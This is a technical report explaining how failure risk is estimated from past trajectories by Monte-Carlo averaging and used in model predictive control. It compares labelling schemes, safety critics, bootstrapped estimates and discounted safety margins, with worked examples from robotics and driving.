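# Monte-Carlo estimation of risk from past experience, and its use in model predictive control

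## What do risk, Monte-Carlo estimation and model predictive control mean?

Some states of a machine must never occur, such as a car off the road, a walking robot on the floor or a reactor above its temperature limit. Monte-Carlo estimation of risk from past experience means judging how dangerous a situation is by counting how often earlier recorded runs that passed through it, or a similar one, ended badly. Model predictive control (MPC) is a method of choosing actions in which a controller simulates several candidate plans over a short stretch of the future, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again. The two complement each other because the simulation stops after a fixed number of steps, while the record of a past run continues to its end and includes what happened later. Researchers in reinforcement learning (where an agent improves its behaviour from experience),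 robotics and control theory have combined them in many ways. No single algorithm goes by this description, and the combination has no founding paper.

### States, policies and trajectories

Most of this work describes the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state from the current state and action, and a reward or cost for every step. For a car, the state might be position, speed and heading, and the action a steering angle and a brake pressure. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. This assumption is convenient but often slightly false. If the state leaves out ice on the road, the same state is more dangerous on some visits than on others, and a risk estimate averaged over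 those visits will be too low for icy roads and too high for clear ones.

Control engineers call reinforcement learning's agent a controller and its environment a plant, and they minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, as Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state, possibly at random. Let a policy π run on the real system from a starting state, write down the states and actions, and the result is a trajectory. Its probability is a product over the steps:

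$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ is the transition rule. The policy appears in every factor of the product. A cautious driver and a reckless one produce different trajectories in the same car on the same road, so the danger of a state depends on the policy followed from there.

### Risk as a probability

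Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, made this precise. They mark out a set Φ of error states, or failure states in the vocabulary of this report, and end the run as soon as it reaches one. The risk of a state x under a policy π is the probability that the run ever gets there:

$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = \mathbf{P}\left(x_i \in \Phi \text{ for some } i \ge 0 \mid x_0 = x\right)$$

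Risk is 1 in a failure state and 0 in a harmless end state, such as a goal at which the run stops. In any other state, risk depends on what the policy does next.

"Risk" has other meanings in this literature, many of which concern how much the total reward varies from run to run. Variance is a poor guide to failure, because a policy that fails every time can still have a predictable total reward. In Geibel and Wysotzki's test problem, a policy that heads for the failure states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals as fast as possible.

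The standard tools of reinforcement learning estimate expected sums of numbers along a trajectory, and a probability doesn't look like one of those. Geibel and Wysotzki get around this with a small construction. They add one extra state, η, to which every run moves after it has ended. The step from a failure state to η carries a signal of 1, and every other step carries 0. A run that fails therefore collects a single 1, for its first and only failure, and any other run collects nothing. The total is either 0 or 1, and the expected value of such a variable is just the probability that it equals 1:

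$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \bar r_i \;\middle|\; x_0 = x\right]$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the signal at step i. (The signal comes on the way out of the failure state, not on the way in, so that the formula also gives the right answer for a run that starts in one.)

The signal must come only once, because otherwise its expected total can differ from the probability of failure. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of driving into a puddle and, when it does, stays there for 20 steps. The probability of failure is 0.1, but the expected number of steps in the puddle is 2, which can't be a probability. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that, in general, the probability of at least one violation is no greater than the expected number of violations. So a limit on the expected number also limits the probability,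 but it can be much too strict. Limiting the robot to an expected 0.1 steps in the puddle would force its chance of entering down to 0.005. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) also shows that a suitable constraint on expected cumulative cost implies one on the probability of violation, but is not equivalent to it.

The equality also fails under discounting. Many algorithms multiply a signal t steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with γ slightly below 1, because this helps the learning converge. The result, which Geibel and Wysotzki call discounted risk, is never larger than the true risk and can be far smaller. With γ = 0.95, a crash that is sure to happen 50 steps ahead has a discounted risk of about 0.08.

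### Limiting risk instead of minimising it

Minimum risk is rarely the aim, since a car is safest when it never leaves the garage. Geibel and Wysotzki instead maximise the policy's value, which is its expected total reward, subject to $\rho^{\pi}(x) \le \omega$ for every starting state of interest, where the user chooses the tolerance $\omega$.

The obvious alternative, a large negative reward for failure, generally makes the agent avoid failure but doesn't show how likely failure still is. It also forces the designer to express the harm of an explosion in units of plant output, which seems wrong when lives are at stake.

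Their algorithm learns value V and risk ρ separately and maximises the weighted difference $\xi V - \rho$. It starts at ξ = 0, where only risk counts, and raises ξ step by step until the risk of some state passes the limit ω. They tried it on a 6×6 grid with failure squares along two edges, where a move goes astray with probability 0.21, and set ω to 0.13. The policy that ignored risk had a mean value of 0.46 and left two squares over the limit. The minimum-risk policy kept every square outside the failure set under the limit, at a mean value of 0.442. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that still respected the limit everywhere. Respecting the limit lowered the mean value only slightly here, but a toy grid is weak evidence about how much it would do so in other problems.

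They also controlled a simulated tank upstream of a distillation column, whose level and concentrations had to stay within bounds with a given probability. This kind of requirement is called a chance constraint, and it is the most natural way to include risk in a controller.

Other common measures of danger differ from risk in this sense:

- Expected total cost adds up the harm along a run and averages over runs, so frequent scratches and a rare disaster can come out equal.
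- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost over a chosen worst fraction of runs, say the worst 5%. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses it because a limit on expected cost takes no account of that tail.
- The worst future safety margin is the lowest value that a signed distance from violation takes at any later time, so it measures how close the run comes to violation, or how far past it, and says nothing about how often. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) defines it for a fixed policy (with the opposite sign), and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for the best actions against the worst disturbances.

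### Monte-Carlo estimation

Nobody can compute $\rho^{\pi}$ exactly for a real car, because nobody has its exact transition probabilities. The Monte-Carlo answer is to sample. Run the policy n times from x, each time to the end, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if run i ended in failure and 0 if it didn't. The estimate is the average:

$$\hat\rho(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i$$

If 6 of 200 runs ended off the road, the estimate is 6/200 = 0.03. Murphy describes the same procedure for rewards, with each run's total reward in place of $Y_i$.

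Mestres and colleagues note that the average over independent runs of the policy is an unbiased estimate, which means that the errors would cancel over many repetitions of the whole exercise. Any single estimate can still be far from the true value, especially when failures are rare. The runs also need to be independent and to come from the policy being assessed, because runs from last year's controller estimate the risk under that controller.

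A Monte-Carlo estimate also can't include a run until that run is over. The usual alternative is a bootstrapped estimate, which replaces the final outcome with the current estimate for a later state.

### The model predictive control loop

An MPC controller needs a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Engineers derive it from physics or fit it to data. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describe what happens at every time step. With a controller that works by sampling, it goes like this:

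1. Observe the current state s.
2. Propose a number of action sequences, each H steps long. H is the planning horizon.
3. Simulate each sequence in the model, starting from s. The resulting sequence of states is a rollout.
4. Score each rollout by adding up the costs of its steps, and reject or penalise those that break a constraint.
5. Execute the first action of the best sequence and drop the rest.
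6. Observe the new state and start again.

Written as an optimisation problem, with f for the model and ℓ for the cost of a step, the controller looks for

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) + \bar V(x_H), \qquad x_0 = s,\quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k)$$

The last term, $\bar V(x_H)$, is a terminal cost, which stands in for everything after the last simulated state. The simplest way to search is random shooting, which draws action sequences at random and keeps the one with the lowest cost. Other solvers use derivatives without listing candidates, but the loop around them is the same.

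MPC computes H actions but uses only the first, so that it can replan from the next observation. If a gust of wind pushes a drone aside, the next plan starts from the drone's new position. This replanning makes MPC a feedback controller, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026).

A single plan has no such feedback, because the controller fixes the whole list of actions before knowing what will happen. Murphy gives an example with two moves, each up or down. Going up first leads at random to one of two states, and each requires a different second move. Every fixed plan that starts with up earns 15 on average, and every plan that starts with down earns 20, so a planner that compares fixed plans goes down. An agent that could observe the state before its second move would go up and earn 30.

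The same gap affects risk. The MPC loop as a whole is a policy, since it turns each observed state into an action, but the risk of one fixed plan isn't the risk of that policy. Reiter and colleagues warn that fixed plans can make predictions under uncertainty unrealistically conservative, because the simulation leaves out the controller's later corrections.

### Why a short horizon can miss danger

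A car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a bend that it can only take at 15. Its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 3 seconds and 67.5 metres to slow down enough. A controller with a horizon of one second plans over at most 30 metres of road.

At 60 metres before the bend, every rollout ends on a straight, empty road. None contains a violation, and the fastest plan scores best, so the car keeps its speed. But it is already too late to slow down enough for the bend, which would take 67.5 metres. Rollouts first reach the bend when the car is about 30 metres away, and full braking from there brings the car into it at roughly 24 metres per second. This happens even though the model made no error and each plan was safe over the period it covered.

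*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes the general problem that limited computing time keeps the horizon much shorter than the task, and plans that look feasible within the horizon can lead to violations afterwards. A longer horizon helps, and three seconds would be enough for this bend, but computation grows with the horizon. A finite horizon by itself also never certifies safety for all later times.

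So a controller that wants the full risk of a plan has to estimate two quantities, the risk within the horizon and the risk after it. Suppose the car follows the plan for H steps and some policy π from then on. Then

$$\mathbf{P}(\text{failure}) = \mathbf{P}(\text{failure within } H \text{ steps}) + \mathbf{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\text{no failure within } H \text{ steps}\}\;\rho^{\pi}(x_H)\right]$$

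The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If 1% of the rollouts fail within the horizon and the rest end in states with an average risk of 4%, the total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04, or just under 5%. In the bend example, the first term is zero and the second is close to 1. A terminal cost or constraint brings the second term into the controller. According to *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026), the ideal terminal cost encodes exactly what MPC lacks beyond its last step.

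### Recorded and simulated samples

"Monte Carlo" can refer to estimating either term, and readers easily confuse the two. Both estimates use the same formula, an average of zeros and ones, but their samples come from different sources.

Monte-Carlo estimation can use recorded trajectories as its samples. These come from the real system, so they contain no modelling error, and they extend beyond any planning horizon. However, the number of samples is limited to what has been collected, and on a real machine each recorded failure means that something broke. The trajectories also reflect the policy that controlled the system at the time, which may differ from the current one.

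In the other use, the samples are simulated rollouts. The controller can generate them for the exact plan it is considering, as many as the computer can run before the next action is due. The rollouts are only as accurate as the model, which must also include some randomness, such as sampled wind or friction. Many MPC controllers use a deterministic model, which produces the same rollout every time it simulates a given plan.

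Random shooting is a search method, though it can be confused with Monte-Carlo estimation because both use random sampling. It draws different plans and keeps the best without averaging anything, so it doesn't estimate risk. The meaning of "rollout" varies. Mestres and colleagues use it for the sampled episodes of a policy, but in this report it always means a simulation, and "trajectory" always means a record.

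When MPC uses past experience, simulated rollouts typically provide the risk within the horizon, and recorded trajectories provide $\rho^{\pi}(x_H)$, the risk after it. A raw record contains only states, actions and an ending, so someone first has to label each state with the outcome that followed it.

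## How are recorded trajectories turned into risk estimates for states?

Once a trajectory ends, every state in it gets the label 1 if the run failed and 0 otherwise. A run of 500 steps gives 500 labelled examples, but they provide much less information than 500 separate runs because they all share one outcome.

When a system has only a few distinct states, the rest is counting:

1. Collect complete trajectories of one policy.
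2. For each trajectory, list the states that it passed through, each of them once.
3. Add 1 to the visit count N(s) of every state on the list. If the run failed, also add 1 to its failure count F(s).
4. After the last trajectory, divide.

$$\hat\rho(s) = \frac{F(s)}{N(s)}$$

Because each trajectory counts at most once per state, this is the first-visit version of the Monte-Carlo estimate. The every-visit version counts each return to the state as a new example. Suppose a delivery robot passes through the same corridor in ten runs. In nine runs it crosses the corridor once and arrives safely. In the tenth it drives in circles, enters the corridor nine times and then crashes. The first-visit estimate of the risk is 1/10, and the every-visit estimate is 9/18, or 1/2. Both approach the true risk as runs accumulate, but with only ten runs the every-visit estimate depends heavily on how many times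 the robot entered the corridor before it crashed.

### An eight-episode log

Here is a complete log of a system with two states, A and B:

| Episodes | States, in order | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | failure |
| 2 | B | failure |
| 3 to 8 | B | safe |

All eight episodes pass through B and two fail, so the estimated risk of B is 2/8 = 0.25. Only one episode passes through A, and it fails, so the estimated risk of A is 1/1 = 1.

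The estimate for A looks wrong. The only recorded step out of A leads to B, and six of the eight runs from B ended safely. If the Markov assumption holds, the risk from B doesn't depend on whether the system came from A, so A should be about as risky as B. The Monte-Carlo estimate doesn't reflect this because it is based only on runs that visited A. A bootstrapped estimate for A would use B's estimated risk of 0.25.

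### States that never repeat

A robot's joint angles and speeds almost never take exactly the same values twice, so almost every N(s) would be 1 and almost every estimate would be 0 or 1, as for A. The estimate for one state therefore has to use the outcomes of similar states. A simple method is to average the labels of the nearest recorded states. The usual method is to train a classifier, typically a neural network that takes a state and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Such a network is called a safety critic, which is the general name for a learned function that predicts danger.

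It isn't obvious that a network should learn probabilities from labels that are only ever 0 or 1. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, explain why it can. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, charges the network −log q for an output q when the label is 1, and −log(1 − q) when the label is 0. If a fraction p of the runs from some state fail, the average charge there is

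$$L(q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = p, so in state B the output that minimises the expected loss is 0.25, even though no single label is 0.25. A sufficiently flexible network with enough data therefore approaches the true risk. With less data, it blends neighbouring states. This makes it useful, but it will also blend two states on either side of a cliff edge.

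Sun and colleagues needed such a critic for emergency stops. A humanoid robot falls over if someone cuts its power, so it needs a stopping routine that brings it into a stable stance, but the routine doesn't work from every state. They took states from logs of normal operation, ran the stopping routine from each one in a simulator, and labelled the state by the result. *SAC-Loco* (2025) does something similar with a four-legged robot. Whenever the robot fails, the algorithm stores the preceding 150 steps, and it later restarts the robot in each stored state to test whether a recovery policy can save it. These labels give the risk under the stopping or recovery policy, which can be far lower than the risk under the policy that put the robot in danger.

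*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) points out that labelling every step of a failed run 1 adds noise, because the run usually starts normally. The paper studies robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motion. The objection holds for an alarm that should go off when something goes wrong. It matters less for a risk estimate, because the same normal-looking states also occur in successful runs, whose 0 labels lower the estimate. But when there are few failed runs, a network may learn a coincidence, for example that dim light is dangerous because the only two failures happened in the evening.

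### Which outcome should the label record?

"This run failed at some point" is only one possible label. Suppose one recorded car run leaves the road by 0.2 metres, and another stays on the road but comes within 0.1 metres of the edge. With a horizon of 25 steps and a discount factor of 0.95, four common labels come out like this:

| Label | 30 steps before leaving the road | 5 steps before leaving the road | Before the near miss |
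|---|---|---|---|
| Failure ever | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Failure within 25 steps | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Discounted failure | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Smallest future safety margin | −0.2 m | −0.2 m | +0.1 m |

The average of the **failure ever** label estimates exactly the risk that Geibel and Wysotzki defined, so it is the right label for a limit on total risk. It counts a crash in one second the same as a crash in an hour. This is a serious problem for a machine that runs indefinitely, because almost any policy eventually fails, which gives every state a risk close to 1. The label also requires a run that continued to its natural end, which many logs don't contain.

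**Failure within H steps.** This label is available H steps after the state, even if the run continues. But when a car approaches a bend too fast, its states are labelled 0 until H steps before it leaves the road, even if braking can no longer prevent the failure. H has to be at least as long as the time between the last chance to avoid a failure and the failure.

The **discounted failure** label is $\gamma^n$ if the run fails n steps later, and 0 if it doesn't fail. Its average is the discounted risk of Geibel and Wysotzki, which the safety critic in *Recovery RL* (2020) also estimates. The drawback is that this average combines the probability of failure with the time until failure. With γ = 0.95, a value of 0.3 can mean a 30% chance of failing immediately or a certain failure in 23 or 24 steps.

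The discounted value can still be read as a real probability. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) interprets the discount factor as the probability that the episode continues for another step. The discounted risk is then the probability that the system fails before the episode ends at a random time, which for γ = 0.95 is after 20 steps on average. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same kind of random-horizon interpretation for the discounted chance of arriving safely at a target set.

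The **smallest future safety margin** is the only one of the four labels that distinguishes a near miss from an easy pass. It also remains informative when the log contains no failures, where the other labels would all be 0. In *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, Serlin and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict it (with the opposite sign) for systems as large as a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables. They combined the worst value over a recorded stretch with the network's own estimate for the last state in that stretch, so they didn't have to wait for the end of a run.

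Their systems are deterministic, so a positive smallest margin means the policy stays safe from that state. In a random system, the average of this label can be very misleading. If half the runs from a state clear the obstacle by 5 metres and the other half overshoot by 1 metre, the mean margin is +2 metres but the risk is 50%. The label also requires a measure of distance to failure, which is easy to define for the edge of a road but much harder for a fall.

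Hindsight labels can also test a trained critic. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) labels each step by the largest cost in the rest of the episode and compares this label with the critic's classification. On three simulated tasks with a drone, a car and a walking robot, the critic had classified the action as safe in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation. These classifications weren't necessarily all wrong, because a bad action later in the episode can cause the violation.

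### Stored cases and learned risk maps

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) applies first-visit averaging to continuous states using a memory of cases, each consisting of a state, an action and a value. The algorithm, PI-SRL, first fills the memory by imitating a safe but mediocre controller. It then runs episodes with the stored actions, records the discounted sum of rewards after the first occurrence of each stored state, and averages these sums over the episodes.

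The averages are reward values, not failure probabilities, but the same loop would estimate risk if it averaged ones for failures and zeros for non-failures. The paper's "risk function" is a separate test of familiarity. It equals 0 if the nearest stored state is within a set distance and 1 otherwise, and when it equals 1 the original controller takes over. A state's familiarity doesn't determine whether it is dangerous, but PI-SRL's definitions exclude dangerous familiar states by assuming that the stored policy never leads from a known state to a failure.

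A memory of this kind worked well for parking a simulated car, where García and Fernández limited it to 207 cases and copied the controller without a collision. In helicopter hovering, they stored every step of 100 episodes, or 600,000 cases, and a policy that looked up the nearest case still kept crashing. Looking up neighbours requires a dense record, which is hard to collect when the state has many variables.

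In *Learned Risk Metric Maps for Kinodynamic Systems*, Allen, Xiao and Rus (2023) trained a neural network on simulated outcomes instead of keeping a memory of recorded ones. From each sampled state, their program simulates 32 random control inputs for two seconds each, and then 32 more from the end of every branch that hasn't hit anything. It averages the outcomes up the tree to get a label between 0 and 1, based on up to 1,024 endings. A network with a single layer of 64 neurons learns to predict this label from what the vehicle can sense locally. On test states, its average error was 0.037 for a simulated car and 0.011 for a simulated quadrotor.

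They tested the car's network as a guardian for a reckless driver that ignored obstacles. When the predicted risk exceeded 0.85, the guardian took over, braked as hard as possible and turned. Collisions ended 55.4% of the runs without a guardian, 29.7% with the network, and 35.1% with a controller based on a control barrier function, a hand-designed function that restricts which actions are allowed. Each figure is uncertain by about 5 points, so the difference between the network and the controller is doubtful. The network had a clearer advantage in speed, taking 2.4 milliseconds per decision against the controller's 53, and the simulated car kept moving while the guardian computed.

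Allen and colleagues label states with the risk of crashing during four seconds of random steering. A competent driver would avoid a crash in many states where random steering causes one 85% of the time. The labels can be used to rank states by danger, but a controller that limits its own risk to 1% couldn't use them as they are.

### A safety critic for a four-legged robot

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a critic with H-step labels for a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They chose these labels because falls develop over several steps. A scuffed foot may have no effect at first but still lead to a state from which the robot can't recover.

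A state gets the label "safe" if the run doesn't terminate within the next H steps, and "unsafe" if it does. In training, an unsafe example whose failure comes n steps later has the weight $0.95^n$ (0.28 at 25 steps), on the grounds that a label is more reliable when the failure is close.

This changes what the network learns. If failures have the weight w and safe outcomes the weight 1, the output that minimises the cross-entropy is no longer p but

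$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

The weight multiplies the odds of failure. If half the runs from a state fail exactly 25 steps later, the network learns a failure probability of 0.22 instead of 0.5.

A second design choice raises the risk estimates, probably by much more than the first lowers them. As the robot learns to walk, falls become rare, and a critic trained only on recent data could lose its ability to recognize them. Ju and colleagues therefore keep safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and fill each training batch with 20% safe and 80% unsafe ones. If 5% of the recorded states actually precede a fall, the batches multiply the odds of failure by 76, and a state with a true risk of 1% gets an estimate of 43%.

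The medical statistics paper *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* examined this effect in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Rebalancing the data didn't improve how well the models ranked patients by risk, but it made them strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome, with larger errors for rarer outcomes. Ju and colleagues expect their buffers to help keep the critic calibrated, which means that its probabilities match observed frequencies. The arithmetic suggests the reverse, unless someone divides the factor of 76 back out. The loss of Sun and colleagues also weights the two outcomes differently, so their argument that the output equals the true probability doesn't strictly apply to their own network. Miscalibration is a problem for a chance constraint, which compares the probability itself with a tolerance, but is acceptable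 for a method that only uses the estimates to identify the safer of two actions.

The loss has further terms that keep the critic's output from changing abruptly along a trajectory or between similar states. These terms also make the output differ from a pure probability.

To allow for errors in the estimate, Ju and colleagues train five critics from different random starting points and combine their estimates using CVaR with a tail of 0.4, which averages the two most pessimistic estimates. If the five critics put the probability of staying safe at 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, the combined value is 0.65, while the plain mean would be 0.82. CVaR usually accounts for variation between runs. Here it accounts for disagreement between critics about one state, so it protects against errors in a critic but not against bad luck in a run.

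The critic is then used in an action filter. If the robot's policy proposes an action that would make the predicted safety fall too quickly, the filter changes the action by about the smallest amount that prevents this. Unlike MPC, the filter simulates no plans and corrects only the current action.

For comparison, they trained another critic with the labels of SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor for humanoid robots. In their version, the first two thirds of a run count as safe and only the last 100 milliseconds, or five steps, as unsafe. Under random pushes, the two critics performed as follows:

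| Measure | Flat ground: Ju and colleagues | Flat ground: SafeFall labels | Uneven ground: Ju and colleagues | Uneven ground: SafeFall labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average warning before a failure, in steps | 30.0 | 12.1 | 24.8 | 16.8 |
| Unsafe cases predicted as safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe cases predicted as unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Accuracy | 61.6% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 54.8% |

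At 50 steps per second, the new critic warned of a failure on flat ground 0.6 seconds in advance, compared with 0.24 seconds for SafeFall. Much of this gain probably comes from the labels alone, since SafeFall labels a state unsafe only in the last tenth of a second before a failure. The new critic missed fewer failures but raised four to five times as many false alarms, as expected when a critic is trained on mostly unsafe examples and averages the most pessimistic estimates.

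The accuracy figures are inconsistent with the error rates. A critic that gets 8.0% of the unsafe cases and 7.4% of the safe ones wrong must have an accuracy above 90%, not 61.6%. At least one of these measures must have a different basis from the one the paper states, so the exact error rates may be unreliable, but the longer warning times don't depend on them.

The robot completed more runs with the filter than with the same learning method and no filter, and more than with a filter based on a neural control barrier function. The unfiltered policy did worst when random noise corrupted its actions, failing almost every time at moderate to high noise rates. Ju and colleagues report these success rates only as curves. All the tests were in simulation, though on rougher ground and with stronger pushes than in training.

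They also compared horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. With H = 1, the filter reacted too late and the robot fell more often under strong disturbances. With H = 50, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, so the filter interfered more and the robot earned less reward. In some conditions the robot also fell more often. They recommend 25 steps, or half a second, as the best compromise, although their table of settings lists a horizon of 5. A longer label horizon can be less safe because the further away a failure is, the more it depends on pushes and footholds that can't be predicted from the current state.

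The main critic takes the state and the action as inputs and needs no dynamics model. Another version takes only a state, so the filter has to predict the next state with a model before applying the critic. On uneven ground with strong pushes, this version at one point predicted a drop in safety to about 0.5, while the critic's value for the state that actually followed stayed close to 1. The filter made corrections that the robot didn't need. An MPC controller that evaluates the last state of a simulated plan also applies its critic to a predicted state, but with model error accumulated over H steps instead of one.

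## Should the estimate wait for the outcome or use the next state's estimate?

A Monte-Carlo label can be computed only after the outcome is known, while a bootstrapped estimate needs only one recorded step because it uses the next state's estimate. The two methods can assign very different risks to the same state from the same log.

### The risk of a state from the risk of the next

Take a state x in which the run has neither failed nor ended. A run from x fails exactly when its continuation from the next state x′ fails, and under the Markov assumption the probability of that is ρ(x′). Averaging over the possible next states gives

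$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is a failure state} \\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is a harmless end state} \\ \mathbf{E}\left[\rho^{\pi}(x')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Temporal-difference learning turns this into an update. After each recorded step from x to x′, it moves the estimate for x a little way towards the estimate for x′:

$$\hat\rho(x) \leftarrow \hat\rho(x) + \alpha\left[\hat\rho(x') - \hat\rho(x)\right]$$

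Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If x′ is a failure state, the estimate for x moves towards 1, and later updates spread the increase to the states before x.

Geibel and Wysotzki also define the risk of taking action u in state x and following π afterwards. Unlike Monte-Carlo estimation, learning this risk from single steps lets data from last year's controller help to assess this year's. The outcome of an old run depends on everything the old controller did until the end. A single step records only how the machine responded to one action, and the update can then use the action that the new controller would take in the next state. This works as long as the critic is accurate for actions that the old controller rarely took.

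Recovery RL's critic uses a discounted form of this recursion that ignores everything after the first failure. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) kept that form, even though its simulated cars drive on after a crash, because the form caps the critic's values.

### When pooling helps and when it misleads

In the eight-episode log, Monte-Carlo estimation gave state A a risk of 1 and bootstrapping gave it 0.25. The bootstrapped estimate is lower because it pools all eight runs through B, including seven that never visited A.

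Pooling is right if B contains everything that affects the future, because the seven other runs are then as informative about A as the one that went through A.

But suppose that A is a kerb that sometimes damages a wheel, and the recorded state doesn't include the wheels' condition. In a larger log, 100 runs reach B over the kerb and 70 of them fail, while 900 reach it by another route and 180 fail. The Monte-Carlo estimate for A is 0.7, which is about right. The bootstrapped estimate is still 0.25, because 250 of the 1,000 runs through B failed. More data won't correct this error, whereas the Monte-Carlo estimate gets more accurate as more runs cross the kerb. Adding the wheels' condition to the state would fix the bootstrapped estimate, but someone would first have to notice that it was missing.

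When the state is complete, pooling can greatly reduce the data needed. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) studies this for systems with a finite number of states. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a failure requires three unlikely steps in a row, each with a probability of 1%, so that one run in a million fails. Estimating this probability to within about 17% by Monte Carlo takes about 33 failures, or 33 million runs. A bootstrapped estimate doesn't require any complete failures in the log. If the log contains 10,000 steps from each of the three stages, each unlikely step occurs about 100 times, and the product of the three frequencies is about as accurate as the Monte Carlo estimate.

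One of Cheng and Weare's test systems moves at random along a line of n states, and they estimated the probability that it reaches one end before the other. If one end is a failure and the other a safe finish, this probability is the risk. As n grows, the risk can shrink exponentially, and the time to reach either end can grow exponentially. They cut the data into short segments, counted how often each state led to each other state, and solved the recursion for all states at once. They proved that the number of recorded steps this method needs for a given relative accuracy grows no faster than n³, while the number Monte Carlo needs can grow exponentially.

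The proof assumes that the segments start in all parts of the state space. When Cheng and Weare instead drew starting states in proportion to how often the system visits them, the error grew exponentially again, and with 80 states the equations usually had no usable solution. Ordinary logs resemble this case because a well-run machine seldom comes near failure. Covering the whole state space means deliberately putting the machine into dangerous states, which is easy in a simulator but expensive on a real machine. The theorem also covers only tables with one entry per state, not neural networks.

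### The recursion for the safety margin

The worst future safety margin has a similar recursion. Let m(x) be the current margin, positive when safe, and M(x) the lowest margin from now on. If the system is deterministic, the lowest margin is either the current one or the lowest one after the next step:

$$M(x) = \min\{m(x),\, M(x')\}$$

This equation is true but doesn't determine the answer. If a car stays parked 5 metres from a wall forever, its next state is its current state, so the equation becomes M = min{5, M}. The right answer is 5, but 3 and −10 also solve it. A learner that starts with a guess of −10 keeps that guess.

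The missing property is contraction. A recursion is a contraction if applying it to any two guesses shrinks the largest difference between them by at least a fixed factor below 1. Repeated updates then lead to a single solution from any starting point. The margin recursion doesn't have this property, since the guesses 3 and −10 for the parked car are just as far apart after an update as before. (The undiscounted risk recursion has the same problem in a state that the system never leaves, unless someone declares it a harmless end state and sets its risk to 0.)

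Fisac and colleagues repaired the recursion in 2019 by adding a discount factor, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* recounts. For a fixed policy it becomes

$$M_\gamma(x) = (1-\gamma)\,m(x) + \gamma \min\{m(x),\, M_\gamma(x')\}$$

The guess now affects only the last term. Taking the minimum can't increase the difference between two guesses, and multiplying by γ reduces it. For the parked car, 5 is now the only solution.

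### What discounting costs

Discounting gives the recursion a single solution, but in general it is no longer the true margin. Suppose a vehicle will keep a margin of 5 metres for 50 steps and then certainly end up 1 metre past the boundary and stay there. Its true risk is 100% and its worst margin is −1 metre. With discounting, the values are:

| Discount factor | Discounted risk | Discounted margin |
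|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | +4.97 m |
| 0.99 | 61% | +1.37 m |
| 0.999 | 95% | −0.71 m |
| 1 (no discounting) | 100% | −1 m |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a controller that tolerates a 1% risk would accept this state. The discounted margin has the wrong sign unless the factor exceeds about 0.996. Both errors make the state look safer than it is.

Published critics have used much smaller factors. SQRL, a well-known risk critic, used 0.7, which makes a certain failure only 13 steps away appear as a risk of just under 1%.

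A factor very close to 1 weakens the contraction, which lets errors build up further. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) quotes a standard bound for the case where a network only approximates each update. An error of ε per update can grow to 2γε/(1 − γ)² in the value of the resulting policy, even if the choice of actions adds no error of its own. The bound is 180ε for γ = 0.9 and 19,800ε for γ = 0.99. These are worst cases, but they explain why many researchers start training with a small factor and raise it gradually.

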